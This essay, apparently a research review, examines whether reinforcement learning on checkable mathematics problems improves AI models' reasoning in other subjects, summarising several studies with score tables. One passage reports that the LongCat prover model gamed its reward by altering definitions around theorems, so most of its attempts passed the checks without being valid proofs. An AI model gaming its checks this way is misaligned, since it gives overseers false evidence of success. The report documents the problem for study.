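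A defender of the programme can answer that explicit premises are easier to monitor. The town could install a gauge that alerts an engineer when the inflow exceeds 0.5 metres an hour, the point beyond which the guarantee no longer applies. With a controller that has merely worked well so far, nobody knows what to watch for. This answer is good for the reservoir but much weaker for the chatbot, because if nobody can write the model, nobody knows what to monitor.

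Proving things about a large neural network directly would also take a huge amount of computation. A more modest plan would leave the network unverified but let it act only by submitting programs. Each program would come with a proof that it meets a specification people have written, and a kernel would check the proof. The plan suits tasks that people can specify, such as encrypting a file. But even then, a program might leak information in a way the specification doesn't cover, such as through the time it takes to run.

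### Borrowed authority

The blog Why Evolution Is True covered the work on Gödel under the title *Two Germans with a MacBook prove that God exists* (2013). A description there calls axioms "assumptions which cannot be proven", then claims they can be proven because they can be written as equations. The researchers' own announcement listed the axioms and definitions, but many people will have seen only the headline.

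Experts can be careless about premises too. Krippendorf and colleagues warn that in physics, as in mathematics, people may stop examining formal statements once a machine has accepted the proofs. They don't think people should formalize every subject. In history, where events have many causes that are hard to model, they think formalization could do more harm than good because it may give "a false certificate of value". They have no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger, since one of the three works for a company that develops formalization tools and another maintains a formal physics library.

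The evidence for both effects comes from individual cases, so it can't establish which is more common. The checks helped by showing that Gödel's premises were contradictory and that a stability condition in physics was incomplete. The harm was avoidable, because it came from people reporting a result without its premises. "God exists if these five axioms about positive properties are true" is a dull headline, but it is accurate and gives readers a reason to ask about the axioms.

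The risk is greatest when the audience can't easily examine the premises and the author benefits from that. Lean can print a list of axioms, but the list isn't enough to protect such an audience because it omits definitions, and the mistake in Gödel's manuscript was in a definition.

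## Whether training on checkable problems improves other reasoning

Training a model on problems with checkable answers might improve its legal advice, even though nobody has written a formal specification of good legal advice. Companies that describe mathematics as a route to general intelligence are counting on something like this transfer. Mathematical practice costs little to produce and is almost unlimited, so if its benefits do transfer, it could improve reasoning even in subjects that nobody ever formalizes. Without that transfer, a model's success in mathematics is little reason to trust it on a subject like housing policy.

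The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two match the stored answer. Those two score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. One common method, GRPO, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The correct attempts get about +1.73 and the others −0.58, so training raises the probability of the words in the correct attempts and lowers it for the others. If all eight attempts fail, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes scarce successes as a typical difficulty, and warns that such rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of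 quality". In most of the experiments below, the program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning.

### Practice and imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. They trained the other to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, using only solutions that reached the right answer. The table gives average scores in per cent, with four tests in each main group.

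| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Both copies of the model got much better at mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning also improved in the other areas tested. Its programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, while the score of the copy trained by imitation fell to 21.9. The imitation-trained copy also became much worse at following instructions.

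The third row excludes one planning test that distorts the average for other reasoning. The original model scored 10.7 on it and the trained copies scored above 65. A jump this large from both methods may partly reflect learning to give answers in the expected form. Without this test, imitation raised the average by about one point and reinforcement learning by about ten. The gains also varied by subject. Reinforcement learning raised the score on difficult science questions from 42.6 to 57.7, but on medical questions only from 37.6 to 40.2.

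Huan and colleagues also looked at more than 20 reasoning models trained by other developers. Those trained by reinforcement learning kept or extended their other abilities better than those trained by imitation. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

This may be because a model trained by practice learns from its own attempts, so training changes less of what it already does. The team compared each trained copy's word choices with the original model's ranking of possible words. On one short puzzle about weights, the copy trained by practice departed from that ranking in 15 places and the copy trained by imitation in 390. For a request to write a resignation email, the imitation-trained copy's changes included many words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which suit a hard problem better than a short letter.

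### Training without an answer key

Both copies in the experiment by Huan and colleagues trained on problems with checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show that those answers caused the improvement. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues varied the problems and the reward separately. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model in the same family, they ran reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many fields collected from the web, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, which scores a whole response by how much people would probably like it and isn't given the correct answer.

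| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Programming (%) | Open-ended requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
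| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Each column shows one test. The last column gives the share of requests for which a language model judge preferred the tested model's answer over one from an old version of GPT-4.

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24.4 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming, and more than doubled the score on open-ended requests. But chat training without an answer key did about as well in mathematics and programming, and much better on open-ended requests, so much of the improvement outside mathematics may come from reinforcement learning in general. The chat requests covered many subjects, so some probably involved calculation or code. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a good reward model may recognize correct reasoning to some extent. Training with checked answers did slightly better on the hardest competition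 problems, with 14.3 per cent correct against 11.7 for chat training.

The science column is a reason to be cautious about claims of transfer. Training on mathematics with an answer check didn't improve the science score, whereas Huan and colleagues saw a 15-point rise on the same test with a larger model and more training. The test has only 198 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

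Yin and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to format their answers. On the mathematics test, only 1.8 per cent of the original model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent, so most of the gain on that test came from better reasoning. Yin and colleagues give no such breakdown for the open-ended requests. The original model had not been trained as an assistant, so some of its rise from 26.5 to 64.2 on those requests may just reflect learning to answer a request.

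### Differences between subjects

Another approach is to collect checkable questions from more subjects, as Ma and colleagues did in 2025 when they trained General-Reasoner on about 230,000 questions from many fields. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, its 4-billion-parameter version scored 50.0 in science, higher than any of Yin and colleagues' own models. On open-ended requests it scored 65.0, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. The additional questions apparently improved its science but not its answers to open-ended requests, at least as the judge scored them.

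Another project, Guru, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six kinds of problems. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily with training on other subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when the models were trained on those problems directly. The researchers point out that language models' earlier training includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and much less of the other three. Training on other subjects may therefore help a model use what it has already learned, but do little for subjects that were rare in its earlier training.

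Transfer can be poor even between formal languages. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model on a language for constraint problems, such as timetabling, lowered its score by 15.8 points when it had to reason by writing programs and by 8.9 points when it had to write for Z3, an automatic solver. If a skill doesn't carry over from one formal language to another, it is unlikely to help with problems stated in ordinary language, such as a tenancy dispute.

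These results make it hard to forecast whether the gains would extend to law or policy. Models' pretraining data includes a lot of legal writing, which would favour transfer if the Guru researchers are right. But the clearest gains were on tests with definite answers, such as programming and multiple-choice science questions.

### Training on formal proofs

Researchers could test whether formal checking gives a special advantage by training two copies of one model on the same theorems with the same amount of computation. One copy would write proofs in Lean for a kernel to check, and the other would write them in ordinary language for a grader. The researchers would then test both copies in other subjects. No one seems to have published exactly this experiment, but several published experiments resemble parts of it.

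Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, rewarded a model for individual steps in logic problems written in English. In one of their examples, a model concludes that Alex has no access to a system because he isn't a manager, although engineers have access too and Alex is an engineer. Their method catches this as follows:

1. The model has to state which premises each step uses, what it concludes and which rule of inference it applies.
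2. A solver takes those premises, adds the opposite of the conclusion, and looks for a situation in which all of them are true.
3. If there is no such situation, the conclusion follows. Here there is one, in which Alex isn't a manager but has access anyway, so the step fails.
4. A step that passes becomes available as a premise for later steps. A well-formed step that doesn't follow earns 0.1, one that follows but misapplies its rule or makes no progress earns 0.3, and a fully correct one earns 1.

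The team compared this with a version that rewarded only the steps leading to a correct answer, without checking whether they were valid. On hard problems, adding the checks raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 37.9 to 44.9 per cent. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, improved only from 90.3 to 92.6 per cent, but the share of its steps that passed the strictest check rose from 57.7 to 90.2 per cent. This is good evidence that a model can get the right answer with bad reasoning, and that checking the steps helps correct that reasoning.

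The evidence on transfer is weaker. Qwen3-8B also improved on two other sets of logic problems, from 88.9 to 90.8 per cent on one and from 80.9 to 94.9 per cent on the other. But it was compared only with the model before training and with one trained by imitation, so rewarding answers alone might have produced some or all of the gain. Every training problem also supplied its premises in formal logic, so the method avoids the translation that makes legal or everyday reasoning hard to check.

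Formal proofs can also be used to train models to find mistakes. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used formal tools to label steps in logic and theorem-proving tasks as right or wrong, then trained models on the labels. On average, these models became better at judging steps in informal reasoning, including on tasks very different from the training ones. Training on formal work therefore improved the grading of informal work, but this improves reasoning only if better grading helps the model being graded.

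The largest experiment, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a small loss in informal reasoning. The team trained a 560-billion-parameter model to translate problems into Lean and prove them. The model proved 93.9 per cent of the theorems in the standard miniF2F benchmark. Compared with an earlier general model from the same team, it did slightly worse on six of eight informal tests, including a drop from 80.5 to 79.2 in science, and slightly better on the other two. The team concludes that the formal training caused some loss of informal ability. But the two models differ in more than their formal training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss the formal training caused.

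Skill at informal reasoning doesn't automatically transfer to Lean either. Gemini 3 Pro, a strong general model, proved only 56.2 per cent of the same theorems. It was much better at translating them into Lean, matching or beating many systems built for that task.

The LongCat team also had to repair its reward. Around the 80th training step, the success rate jumped because the model had found ways to alter the definitions and commands around a theorem without changing the theorem itself. In a later sample of 1,024 attempts by the cheating model, 97.6 per cent passed the original checks but only 27.9 per cent passed a stricter inspection. After the repair, the model produced valid proofs for 48.7 per cent.

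### Formal and informal routes to mathematical results

Both formal and informal systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, even though mathematics is where formal checking should help most. Harmonic's Aristotle wrote its proofs in Lean, while models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked informally. The informal models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, according to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an unsigned briefing. So neither approach was necessary for this level of performance. The results don't show which is more efficient, because the systems used different models and unknown amounts of computation.

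*Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) argues that proving theorems in ordinary language suits language models better than proving them in a proof checker such as Lean, because it draws on their strength with natural language. It treats recognizing which technique a problem needs as the difficult part, and Lean can't teach that directly. Lean's advantage is that it can check whether the finished proof is correct.

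OpenAI's results in 2026 mostly followed this division of labour. The model behind the ten results of August, an internal version of Astra, wrote the Lean code only after it had found the arguments. OpenAI says finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) takes to mean per problem. He also notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, so we can't tell from the ten successes how reliable its informal reasoning was.

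The Navier-Stokes solution had a similar timetable. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the equations and converged on a solution after 88 hours. Formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. But TechSpot reports that the agents used Lean, so they may have checked parts of the argument during the search. Researchers also carried useful ideas from one group of agents to another. OpenAI says the published paper and the Lean code may contain two distinct proofs. If they do, the formalization stage must have involved some discovery too.

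According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. It did less to help them understand it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, as saying "The paper is not written for humans" about the 166-page manuscript.

The Riemann Hypothesis proof appeared first as Lean code, so formal work may have played a larger part in that discovery, but the order of publication doesn't establish how Claude found the argument. The accounts of OpenAI's discoveries also don't describe how the company trained its models. If those models had practised on Lean proofs, formal checking could have contributed to an informal discovery through training done months before anyone posed the problem.

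### Three explanations for transfer

When a model trained on mathematics improves at another subject, it may have acquired general habits, such as checking its work and abandoning a method that isn't working. The two subjects may also overlap, since many science questions require algebra. Or the model may have learned to make better use of longer answers. How much improvement to expect in a subject such as law depends on which explanation is right. Good habits should help with a contract dispute, algebra mostly won't, and longer reasoning would help only where more thought leads to a better answer.

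Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made connecting words such as "But" and "So" more likely, as one would expect if the model was learning habits of argument, but they didn't test whether those words caused the improvement. The Guru results fit overlap better, because habits alone should have helped with logic puzzles too. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain on checkable tests was already there after 1,000 prompts, which is very little material for learning new mathematics. However, the trained models they tested on difficult competition problems beat the original even when each had 32 attempts per problem, so training had done more than make the model produce its existing best answer more often.

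The easiest explanation to test is that the trained model writes longer answers. Suppose that before training, a model gets 40 per cent of a set of questions right in 500 words and 55 per cent in 2,000. After training, it writes 2,000 words without being asked to and gets 55 per cent right. The training has taught it to write more, and asking the original model for longer answers would have given the same benefit. But if the trained model gets 50 per cent right when limited to 500 words, length can't explain the ten-point gain.

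*GlyphBench* (2026) controls for both length and overlap. It trains copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on games, on 100 mathematics problems or on 100 programming problems. All copies then attempt the same set of separate reasoning problems under the same output limits. If the copy trained on games improved as much as the one trained on mathematics, shared subject matter would be an unlikely explanation, and habits would be a better one. To test habits more directly, researchers could delete the passages in which a trained model checks its work, have it continue from the edited text, and see how much of the gain disappears. They could also tell the untrained model to check its work and see how much of the gap between it and the trained model closes.

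For law or policy, someone also has to judge the answers. A reward model would be a poor judge, because the systems may have learned to produce answers that a similar model scores highly. Lawyers could instead mark the model's advice on questions that need no calculation, comparing answers from before and after its mathematical training without knowing which were which. That experiment would be slow and expensive, but it would test the companies' claim much more directly than another mathematics score.
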